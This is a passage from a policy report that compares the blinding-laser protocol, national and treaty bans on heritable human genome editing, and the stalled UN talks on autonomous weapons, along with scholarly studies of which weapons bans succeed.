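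The exemption for dazzlers largely answers this objection. The author complains that the ban on using tear gas in war forces soldiers to kill people they could otherwise have stopped harmlessly. Under the laser ban, a guard who wants to stop a driver without shooting may still dazzle him, and has no need to destroy his sight. The definition in Article 4 also makes some allowance for medical progress. If surgeons learned to repair a retina burned by a laser, the injury would no longer be "uncorrectable", and a weapon that caused it might fall outside the ban.

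Lasers that burn people may still be unlawful under the rule against unnecessary suffering, and states could still write a protocol about them. Negotiators left them out in 1995 because a blinding weapon was on the market and there was no comparable weapon for burning soldiers, but that is not a reason to leave the gap open.

### Membership and compliance

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* entered into force on 30 July 1998. By March 2025 it had 111 parties, including China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States, according to the UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. Iran, North Korea and Syria are not parties to the parent convention. At first the protocol formally covered only wars between states, because a planned extension to civil wars depended on the landmine talks, which broke down in Vienna. A 2001 amendment to the convention extended coverage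 to civil wars for countries that accept the amendment, and 90 had done so by March 2025.

No inspectors check whether states comply. Austria proposed an article requiring parties to consult one another about suspected problems, but negotiators ran out of time for it. In November 1995, weeks after the conference, US Army lawyers wrote that states had not outlawed the blinding of individual soldiers. Two members of Congress protested that this interpretation would make the protocol meaningless, and Perry rejected it in May 1996.

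Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that blinding lasers had never been produced or used in armed conflict, and suggested that the stigma of the ban had helped. The claim that they were never produced is too strong, given the American prototypes and the weapon that Norinco exhibited. Doswald-Beck saw signs in 1996 that Norinco had withdrawn the ZM-87. In 2003, however, American officials suspected that North Korean troops had aimed a ZM-87 at two US helicopters near the border with South Korea, though nobody was hurt.

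It is also hard to tell how much of the restraint is due to the law, because armies had little use for the weapons. The best evidence that the ban made a difference is that the United States cancelled a signed contract during the talks.

Later disputes have mostly concerned lasers whose effects were temporary or minor. In 2018 the United States said lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two airmen. China denied this. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a laser, and China said it had only been measuring distance. Even if both accusations were true, Article 1 would not cover a device designed to dazzle, and neither incident took place in a war.

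China has since developed a larger laser, the LY-1, which it displayed at a military parade in September 2025. *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur, 2026) describes it as a dual-use system that raises urgent legal concerns. A laser built to shoot down drones or missiles is lawful under the protocol even if it could also blind a pilot. To show that the LY-1 is illegal, a critic would need evidence that China designed it to blind people permanently as one of its combat functions, and the laser's power alone does not prove that.

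## Heritable human genome editing, 1997 to 2026

Doctors can treat some inherited diseases by changing the DNA in a patient's cells. If they made the same change in an embryo and used that embryo to start a pregnancy, the child would carry the change throughout its body and could pass it on. A European treaty banned this practice, called heritable genome editing, in 1997. Blinding lasers were already on sale when diplomats banned them, but the 1997 treaty came about fifteen years before CRISPR, the tool that made editing an embryo practical.

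### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

CRISPR uses a guide molecule to lead an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, where the enzyme cuts both strands. The cell repairs the cut, and scientists try to steer the repair by supplying a corrected piece of DNA for the cell to copy. In 2023 the FDA approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) also describes how doctors in Philadelphia changed a single letter of DNA in the liver cells of a boy born in 2024 with a dangerous metabolic disorder.

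These treatments target somatic cells, the body cells that do not produce eggs or sperm, so an error will probably not pass to the patient's children. But they often cost millions of dollars, and getting the editing tool to the right organ is hard. In 2022 a 27-year-old man died of an immune reaction to the virus that carried his treatment. An embryo is an easier target because it starts as a single cell in a dish. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded an embryo-editing company, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

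The enzyme sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place, causing what is called an off-target change. Even when it cuts in the right place, the cell may add or lose letters during the repair, or lose a whole chromosome. In one 2020 study that Undark cites, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of off-target changes. Newer tools avoid cutting both strands and make fewer mistakes. In a recent study of one such tool, prime editing, fewer than one in 500 edits to somatic cells caused an unintended insertion or deletion.

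Better tools may still leave an embryo with a mixture of edited and unedited cells, a condition called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. Suppose an embryo has 100 cells, ten of them contain a harmful error, and the clinic tests five at random. The test will miss the error about 58% of the time. A clinic may learn even less from a real test, because the cells usually come from the outer layer of the embryo, which becomes the placenta. In 2020 a commission of American and British scientific academies found it "difficult to envision" how anyone could confirm before pregnancy that every cell was correct.

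If an error is also present in the cells that become the child's eggs or sperm, later generations can inherit it.

### Four forms of the ban

| | What it forbids | Penalty | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 (1997) | Changing a person's genome in order to change their descendants' genomes | Left to each country | The parties amend the treaty |
| US budget clause (since 2015) | Using federal money to consider a trial that involves heritable changes to embryos | None of its own | Congress leaves it out of a yearly spending law |
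| China's Criminal Law (amended 2020) | Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or animal | Up to seven years in prison and a fine | The legislature repeals it |
| Japan's embryo law (2026) | Implanting an edited embryo in a person or animal | Up to ten years in prison, a fine of 10 million yen, or both | The legislature repeals it |

The Oviedo Convention is a human rights treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU. Article 13 permits changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". Because this condition concerns the aim, a cancer treatment that happens to alter a patient's sperm remains lawful. The Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies* presents the article as an answer to fears of genetic enhancement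 and germline engineering (changes to eggs, sperm or embryos).

*Heritable genome editing in human beings* (Schennach, 2023), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, states that the Oviedo Convention bound 30 countries by 2023. Britain and Germany were not among them. Beriain, Armaza and Sánchez (2019) argued in *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention* that people often misread the treaty. That view became harder to defend in 2022, when a committee re-examined Article 13 and decided not to change it. The Council's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* state that nobody may use embryos for procreation after an intervention meant to alter descendants. Researchers may still study such embryos in the laboratory if national law allows it and they have ethical approval.

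The American ban works through a clause in the annual federal spending bill. A company must apply to the FDA before testing a new drug in people, and it may start 30 days later unless the agency objects. The clause forbids the FDA to spend money receiving an application that involves a heritable change to a human embryo, and says that no such application can take effect, so the 30-day period never starts. Congress has renewed the clause every year for about a decade. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it appears again as section 734 of the 2027 spending bill that the House passed in June 2026.

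This clause stops the FDA from even reviewing evidence that a treatment is safe, which an ordinary licensing rule would allow. But it lapses unless Congress renews it, so supporters of editing do not need to repeal a permanent law. It also leaves privately funded laboratory research legal in most states, although a separate provision bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos.

China's provision followed a scandal that began in November 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A third child was born later. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, because the twins' father had the virus. Clinics could already protect a child in this situation by washing the sperm, so the girls had little to gain from the edits. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect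 people against HIV.

Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited what He Jiankui did but set no criminal penalty. In 2019 a court instead convicted him of practising medicine illegally, an offence written for unlicensed doctors, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. USC's *Build-A-Baby* reports that he and two collaborators had forged ethics documents. In December 2020 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). Guidelines from 2024 forbid clinical research "currently" but say that officials could consider it once scientists have resolved the safety problems and society broadly agrees. In this report's terms, China has both a criminal ban and an ethical moratorium.

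Japan had relied on guidelines until its parliament passed a law on 17 July 2026. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026), the law also covers embryos made from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Basic research stays legal, but researchers must send the government a plan and wait 60 days, and the government can order them to change or stop the work. In October the education ministry proposed revising five sets of research guidelines and scrapping a sixth to match the law, according to 日本時事新聞's *ゲノム編集胚の規制法施行に向け、ヒト胚・ES細胞など5指針を改正し1指針を廃止* (2026).

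The Chinese and Japanese laws both set the legal limit at implantation of an edited embryo. That step is easy to define but hard to detect, because an edited baby looks like any other and the parents have good reason to keep quiet.

### How many countries forbid it

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, examined 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96 of them. Those 96 countries divide as follows:

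| | Use in pregnancy | Laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly permit | 0 | 11 |
| Prohibit | 75, of which 5 allow exceptions | 23, of which 4 allow exceptions |
| Unclear or silent | 21 | 62 |

Marcy Darnovsky, one of the researchers, said that with such wide agreement a global treaty "could be within reach" (Center for Genetics and Society, *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*). Darnovsky runs the center, which campaigns for tighter control of these technologies.

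The count gives a guideline the same weight as a criminal law. It also cannot show whether anyone enforces a rule, or whether a country objects to heritable editing in principle or is only waiting for it to become safer. China already prohibited heritable editing on paper in 2018, but He Jiankui went ahead. Levrier disputed how the survey had classified France, Mexico and Japan. In *Response to Levrier re*, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) replied that he had not documented his objections, and that they had classified the texts as written, without examining each country's legal context or predicting what courts would do.

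Some official positions on heritable editing have softened. In 2021 the main professional society for stem cell research moved it from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". In 2024 South Africa's health department issued guidelines that Zou and colleagues describe as more encouraging than those of other countries.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain forbids doctors to implant an edited embryo but lets them make another kind of heritable change, one involving mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Mitochondria have 37 genes of their own, besides the roughly 20,000 in the nucleus, and children inherit them only from their mothers. Faults in these genes cause disease in about one birth in 5,000, which can include blindness and fatal heart disease.

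In pronuclear transfer, the method Britain uses, an embryologist fertilises one egg from the patient and another from a healthy donor. Some hours later, each egg contains two packets of nuclear DNA, one from the egg and one from the sperm. The embryologist removes the packets from the donor's egg and replaces them with the couple's. The child gets its nuclear DNA from the couple and nearly all of its mitochondrial DNA from the donor. A daughter will pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children.

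Parliament legalised the treatment in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which already regulated fertility clinics, must license the clinic and approve each patient. It can approve a patient only if it finds a significant risk that a child would develop serious mitochondrial disease.

Parliament does not issue reasons for its votes, but ministers gave their own. They said that some women had no other way to have a healthy child who was genetically their own, and that expert panels had reviewed the techniques three times and found no evidence that they were unsafe. Ministers admitted that the change was heritable but denied that it was "genetic modification", a term they reserved for heritable changes to nuclear DNA. They said that nuclear genes, not mitochondrial ones, determine a person's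 appearance and character.

That definition was convenient, but it also marks a boundary that a regulator can enforce, because replacing a child's mitochondria cannot make the child taller. The 2023 parliamentary assembly report draws the same line, recommending a total ban only on editing nuclear DNA.

The first detailed British results came out in July 2025. Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, report that 22 women had eggs fertilised for the treatment and eight became pregnant. Seven had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins, and the eighth was still pregnant. Some of the mother's mitochondria are carried over with the nuclear DNA, so the treatment does not always eliminate the fault. Faulty copies made up 0 to 16% of the mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood.

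Those levels were too low to cause disease, according to the companion paper, *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop et al., 2025). All eight children were healthy at birth and developing normally. One later had an abnormal heart rhythm, which responded to drugs, and another had a form of epilepsy that went away without treatment. The doctors could not tell whether the procedure had contributed to either condition.

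Eight children are too few to rule out a serious problem. In an earlier study of infertile couples who used a related technique, one baby in six got 40% to 60% of its mitochondrial DNA from its mother, although very little had been transferred with the nucleus. If that happened when the mother had a severe fault in her mitochondrial DNA, the treatment could fail.

The HFEA had approved all 32 applications it had decided, which does not by itself show leniency, because the clinic had screened out most cases first. Doctors had received 196 referrals and offered embryo testing to women who could probably produce embryos with few faulty mitochondria. Donation was mainly for women whose mitochondria were all, or nearly all, faulty.

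Britain and Australia are the only countries where the law regulates pronuclear transfer, according to *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA*. The American budget clause blocks both pronuclear transfer and embryo editing. Clinics in countries without rules now routinely sell "three-person IVF" to foreign patients, as the Center for Genetics and Society noted in November 2026, citing an investigation by the news site STAT. Some promote it as a general fertility treatment without evidence that it works.

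Mitochondrial donation and embryo editing both make heritable changes, so heritability cannot be the whole reason that Britain permits the first and bans the second. Mitochondrial donation had patients with no good alternative, a boundary that excluded enhancement, and a regulator that could examine each case. The same regulator could oversee embryo editing, but the case for embryo editing is weaker on the other two points.

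### The case for the ban and its critics

Few couples need embryo editing to have a healthy child. Sickle cell disease, for example, requires two faulty copies of a gene. If each parent has one faulty copy, about a quarter of their embryos will have the disease, and a clinic can test the embryos and implant a healthy one. Testing fails only if both parents have two faulty copies, because then every embryo does too. A dominant disease requires just one faulty copy, so testing fails if either parent has two.

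A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that couples in this position have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. But India may have 200 such couples because of the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands because of sickle cell disease. These couples could adopt, use donated eggs or sperm, or have their child treated after birth, though most African families can't afford treatments that cost millions.

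Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises the editing company Preventive, would start with these couples and later include women who produce few embryos. If one parent has a single faulty copy of a gene that causes a dominant disease and the couple has only two embryos, there is a one in four chance that both are affected. Editing might save the couple several rounds of IVF. But current methods edit the embryo before anyone can test it, so doctors would also expose healthy embryos to the risks of editing.

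Max Berry, a biologist who wants to edit embryos, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that there was "not really any benefit" in using editing against disease, because genetic testing already works for almost everyone. On his slide, he described germline modification as only for enhancement. He thus agrees with his opponents that B, the benefit over substitutes, is small for medical uses.

Enhancement is also what many opponents fear most. Bioethicists quoted in NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025) call the movement today's version of eugenics, the discredited effort to breed supposedly superior people. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, worries less about parents who are eager to enhance their children than about reluctant parents who might feel obliged to. He gives the example of a parent who has suffered racial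 discrimination and might feel obliged to change a future child's skin colour.

A critic of the ban could argue that the law should allow editing for listed diseases and forbid everything else. The HFEA already decides which conditions justify embryo testing. Such a list is reasonable for a country with a strong regulator, and enhancing complex traits such as intelligence may not work anyway, because those traits depend on many genes and on upbringing. The list is less reassuring in places where clinics already sell mitochondrial procedures to anyone who pays.

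The objection that future people cannot consent to being edited is stronger against experiments than against heritable editing in general. Future people also cannot consent to being conceived or to inheriting sickle cell disease, and parents make serious medical decisions for children all the time. The same objection would rule out mitochondrial donation. In an experiment, however, an adult can refuse to join or can leave, while a child born from an edited embryo would be a subject for life.

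Safety is the most widely shared objection. Critics of the ban point out that every child is born with dozens of new mutations, so a few more might make little difference. But a missing chromosome is much worse than a typical natural mutation. Schennach would keep the ban even if editing became safe and effective, because he thinks it crosses an ethical line. For a legislator who agrees, no value of m, the share of harm that safeguards remove, would be high enough to justify lifting the ban.

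### The ten-year moratorium call

On 27 May 2025 three organisations that represent the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), Bruce Levine, a past president of one of the three, says scientists lack the tools to make editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". The organisations also want to strengthen legal bans, limit access to equipment and materials, and deny funding and academic rewards to scientists who proceed without permission.

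They have a stake in the outcome. Their members include companies that sell somatic treatments for sick children, the main alternative to embryo editing, and they say openly that a premature attempt could damage the whole field's credibility. Still, the moratorium looks sensible by the reasoning in the first section. Few patients would lose anything by waiting ten years, and laboratories could learn much in that time about off-target changes and mosaicism.

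A conference abstract from Columbia University and the testing company Genomic Prediction reported that base editing, which changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands, was efficient and precise in human embryos. Dieter Egli, one of its authors, cautioned that nobody had tested such tools extensively in embryos. *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, published in The Irish Times in June 2026, reported on new embryo research with base editing and said the technique might make it possible to engineer embryos.

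These results weaken the safety objection, particularly the fear of broken or missing chromosomes. They cannot settle it, because many countries require scientists to stop growing embryos after 14 days, and embryo experiments cannot show how an edited child will develop or whether an adult will fall ill at 50. Unless someone violated it, a ten-year moratorium would therefore expire without the most important evidence.

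### Companies that want to change the law

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced Manhattan Genomics, the first company to say publicly that it planned to make gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). The company said it was lobbying to revise the American budget clause. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which aims to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

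Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States and follow federal and state rules. Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio, which advertises genes for height and intelligence, has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Berry said a group with enough money could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months, but the organisations that called for a moratorium think the necessary safety research will take much more than a decade.

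International rules would do little to stop such a group. The World Health Organization's 2021 governance framework called for a review after three years, but none had appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*. Patents provide an unexpected safeguard. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base and prime editing, forbids its licensees to use them for human germline modification. A company that ignored this could be sued in any country where the institute holds a patent.

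He Jiankui's experiment remains the only publicly known case of births from edited embryos. The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he did not get approval and has not gone ahead. This is some evidence that rules restrain scientists who work openly, but it is weak evidence about the future because hardly anyone with money was trying to produce such births until 2025.

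### Whether a heritable edit is irreversible

A family can remove a known heritable edit in two generations using ordinary embryo testing. Much of the case against heritable editing rests on the claim that nobody can take a change back once it enters the human population, which is too strong for a known edit in one family. Suppose a woman has the edit on both copies of a gene and her partner has no edited copies. Each of their children will inherit one edited copy. If those children also have partners without the edit, about half of their embryos will not carry it, and a clinic can select one of these. A future editing tool might restore the original sequence sooner.

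This weakens the irreversibility objection without defeating it. In Sunstein's terms, reversal preserves some flexibility for later generations, but it does nothing for the first child or anyone else the edit has already harmed. Descendants would need to know about the edit, pay for IVF and want to remove the edit, and a government that forced them to remove it would be practising something close to eugenics. They also could not select against an off-target change that nobody had noticed.

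A better answer would be "one-generation" editing, which would change the child but leave later generations unaffected. Schennach notes that researchers are exploring it. Mitochondrial donation can already be limited to one generation by using only male embryos, because men do not pass on their mitochondria. An American expert panel recommended starting this way in 2016, but Britain did not adopt that limit, and four of the eight children in the 2025 results are girls.

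The four laws also differ on one-generation editing. Article 13 forbids changes aimed at descendants, and the American clause covers "heritable" modifications, so an edit designed not to be passed on by the child could arguably fall outside both. China and Japan forbid implanting an edited embryo, whether or not its descendants would inherit the change.

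## Autonomous weapons and the study of which bans succeed, from 2013

In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons before armies came to depend on them. Supporters of a ban cited the treaty on blinding lasers as a precedent. Sceptics cited the failed attempts to ban crossbows and aerial bombing. To find out which comparison was better, several scholars studied past weapons bans and asked what the successful ones had in common.

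### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored "target profile", such as the shape, heat and speed of a type of vehicle, and strikes when something matches. The user therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

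Suppose a drone operator picks out a tank on a screen, the radio link fails, and the drone follows that tank and hits it. The drone is not autonomous under this definition, because a person chose the target. If the operator instead sends a drone to a valley to attack anything that looks like a tank, that drone is autonomous, even if it differs from the first only in its software.

A weapon can be autonomous without any AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, along with the guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Mines aside, armies typically use such weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Most operate where there are no civilians, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene.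 But armies are now investing in swarms and in loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to attack.

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, defined autonomous weapons in much the same way and concluded that several countries already had them. At the time, both supporters and opponents of a ban mostly assumed that such weapons did not yet exist. If Crootof was right, a general ban would take away weapons that armies already valued, which is much harder than stopping them from acquiring new ones.

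### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It would ban those that target people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second ban would probably cover a weapon whose machine-learning software changes its behaviour after launch.

The ICRC would limit the time, area and number of strikes for all other autonomous weapons. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only in places without civilians. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off. Where supervision is not feasible, the ICRC would require a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself.

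The proposal treats people and missiles differently because a commander must judge whether an autonomous weapon's attacks will be lawful before activating it, and that judgment has to hold for every strike that follows. An incoming missile will still be a lawful target in ten minutes, but a soldier may surrender or collapse from a wound in that time, and attacking him would then be illegal. A lorry's status may also change during the day if it delivers ammunition and then carries food. The landmine treaty makes a similar distinction between people and vehicles.

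Some arguments for a ban would weaken if the technology improved. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that automation could make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. But in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, calls leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm "a moral red line". Better sensors and safeguards would not resolve that objection, just as better safeguards would not resolve Schennach's objection to embryo editing.

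Crootof objected that an earlier version of this argument was a moral claim, not a legal one. No treaty requires a person to make a considered decision before each killing, and armies already use automated weapons that do not meet that standard, with little criticism. This is a good answer to people who say autonomous weapons are already illegal as a class. It is weaker against the Red Cross proposal, which would create new law and leave most defensive systems now in service legal.

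### Thirteen years of talks

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for national moratoria on testing, producing and using lethal autonomous robots. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the parent treaty of the laser protocol, agreed to discuss the subject. More than eighty states sent representatives to the first meeting on it in May 2014, where a Dutch delegate said that no disarmament issue had ever attracted interest so quickly.

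Progress after that was slow. A formal group of government experts began work in 2017. In 2019 the parties affirmed that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, which created no new obligations, and in 2021 they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, but its resolutions are not binding. The convention can produce binding rules, but it works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

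The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the last good chance to meet the deadline. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia held up the conference on its first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines.

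According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". Over the following night, supporters of a treaty accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" in place of "protocol". At about two on Saturday morning the text still included an instruction for states to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

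The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies described the result in similar terms. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it also fell short. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

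Campaigners say people will die because of the delay. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year. But people still control those drones remotely, so the figure shows how deadly cheap drones are without measuring how much worse autonomy would make them.

### Three studies of past bans

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, examined thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear bombs, to find which of their features made states willing to restrict them. He thinks effectiveness probably matters most. A weapon can be effective because it reaches enemies that other weapons cannot. Flamethrowers can reach soldiers inside a bunker, so states have restricted the use of incendiary weapons only near civilians, despite the horrific burns they cause. A weapon can also be effective because it can win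 a war outright, which helps explain why nuclear powers have refused to give up their bombs.

States are also more willing to ban a weapon that they have not yet deployed. Watts adds that widely deployed weapons are harder to ban but "by no means prohibition proof", and cites landmines and cluster bombs, which campaigners succeeded in banning after decades. A weapon is easier to ban if army surgeons cannot treat its wounds in the usual way. For example, states readily banned weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays, because a surgeon would have to search for the pieces by hand. A weapon's notoriety and its potential to disrupt the existing military order also matter.

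In Watts's survey, a weapon's newness had no consistent effect on whether states accepted limits on it. States accepted early limits on bombing from balloons and on chemical and biological weapons, but they resisted early limits on submarines, nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. This complicates the argument that governments should always act early. Armies give up less under an early ban, but nobody yet knows how useful the weapon will become. The ban on bombing from balloons lost most of its support once aircraft improved.

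Crootof compared nine attempted or enacted bans and counted a ban as successful only if states adopted it and it then limited the weapon's use. Four failed: those on crossbows, aerial bombing, submarines and nuclear weapons. Most of the failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and could do something no other weapon could, at least at the time. In the first section's terms, B was large because these weapons had no substitute.

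According to Crootof, a ban is more likely to succeed if it defines the weapon clearly and narrowly. Governments then know what they are giving up when they join, they are less likely to fund research on something plainly illegal, and other countries can recognise a violation. An earlier, weaker rule also helps, as it did with landmines. Claims that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering do little by themselves, because campaigners make them about nearly every weapon. Public pressure helped bring about the landmine treaty, but decades of it have not abolished nuclear weapons.

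*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a 2022 study by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, separates how desirable a ban is from how feasible it is. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value and on how horrible people find it. Feasibility depends on whether states can draw a clear line, comply with it and check on one another, and on how many of them have to agree. This distinction helps explain some mixed results, such as the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which was widely desired but hard to verify. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but that agreements on particular uses may be possible.

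### Lasers and autonomous weapons compared

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic argued in *Precedent for Preemption*, in November 2015, that the laser ban was a model for banning killer robots. Later that month, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015), Crootof merged Watts's factors with the earlier eight into a list of twelve and applied it to both weapons. The main contrasts were these:

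| Factor | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Useful, but dazzlers could often do the same job | Unmatched where people would die or react too slowly |
| Novelty | States understood the effects | No other weapon acts so independently |
| Deployment | No army had used them in combat | Armies already use them |
| Unnecessary suffering | Likely, since a milder weapon exists | Not inherent, since they mainly deliver other weapons |
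| Public concern | Strong | Strong |
| Clarity of the ban | Clear and narrow | No agreement on what "fully" autonomous means |

Crootof also expected violations to be hard to detect, because an outside observer cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Only one of the twelve factors, public concern, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof therefore recommended regulating them instead, with a new framework treaty if possible. Eleven years later there is still no treaty of any kind, so the pessimism about a ban was justified, but states have not yet adopted the regulation Crootof hoped for either.

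The scores depend on treating autonomous weapons as one class, and several would change under the Red Cross proposal. A ban limited to weapons that target people is narrower and easier to define, and it lets armies keep autonomous weapons for missile defence, the clearest example of a job that needs superhuman reactions. However, it does little to make violations easier to detect, and the war in Ukraine has probably raised the military value of the weapons it would ban, since a drone that finds its own targets keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link.

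Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, as quoted by Crootof, conceded that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare" and that autonomous weapons could revolutionise it, but concluded that this difference made an early ban "even more pressing". Crootof objected that the same difference makes states less willing to give up autonomous weapons. They can both be right, because Human Rights Watch's claim is about how desirable a ban is and Crootof's is about how feasible it is.

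Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2021) put more weight on what campaigners do. Their *How (not) to stop the killer robots* compared the campaign with earlier ones against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and argued that it had copied a strategy that did not suit its target. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, rather than an object that a treaty can name, such as a landmine. Campaigners had also relied heavily on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, which better technology might refute. Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners instead stress human dignity and ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control.

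The Red Cross has since made both kinds of argument, but states have still not agreed to negotiate. That does not refute Rosert and Sauer, because no argument works well in a forum where an opponent has a veto. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions faced the same obstacle and got their treaties by leaving the convention and negotiating among willing governments. Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons must now do the same. The United States and Russia would probably not join such a treaty, though American restraint on landmines before 2024 suggests a treaty can influence a country that never joins.

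### How far to trust the lists

These studies rest on very few cases. Twelve yes-or-no factors can combine in 4,096 ways, but Crootof had only nine bans to learn from, so somebody who knows how each ban turned out can always find a combination that explains the outcome. Crootof says that the original list of eight factors is not exhaustive and does not weigh them against one another, so counting how many favour a ban is only a rough guide.

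The scores also depend on judgments made after the event. In 2015, Watts treated chemical weapons as only questionably effective and thought this explained why states agreed to ban them. Crootof wrote the same year that chemical weapons "have proven their utility in many situations" and used them to show that states can ban an effective weapon. A scholar who knows that a ban held may be inclined to conclude that the weapon was never very useful.

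The choice of cases causes a different problem. Scholars study bans that somebody campaigned for, so every weapon in the sample had already aroused some public concern. Without weapons that nobody tried to ban, they cannot tell how much that concern matters. The laser ban has a related weakness as a precedent. The weapon's low military value, the ban's narrow wording and the campaign against the weapon all made a ban more likely, so scholars cannot tell from this one case which of them mattered.

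Writers define a ban's success differently, and their assessments can change over time. The ICRC lists the 1868 ban on exploding bullets among the most successful examples of humanitarian disarmament, although armies later ignored its weight limit. In 2015 Crootof cited an American promise to stop making or acquiring landmines as a sign that the landmine treaty was working. The United States has since reversed that promise and five countries have withdrawn from the treaty, so anyone assessing it today would probably rate it lower.

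### Restraint outside the military

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for technologies that people held back from despite strong incentives to use them. Its case studies cover geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. These case studies are a useful check on the weapons studies, from which readers might conclude that people only give up technologies of little value.

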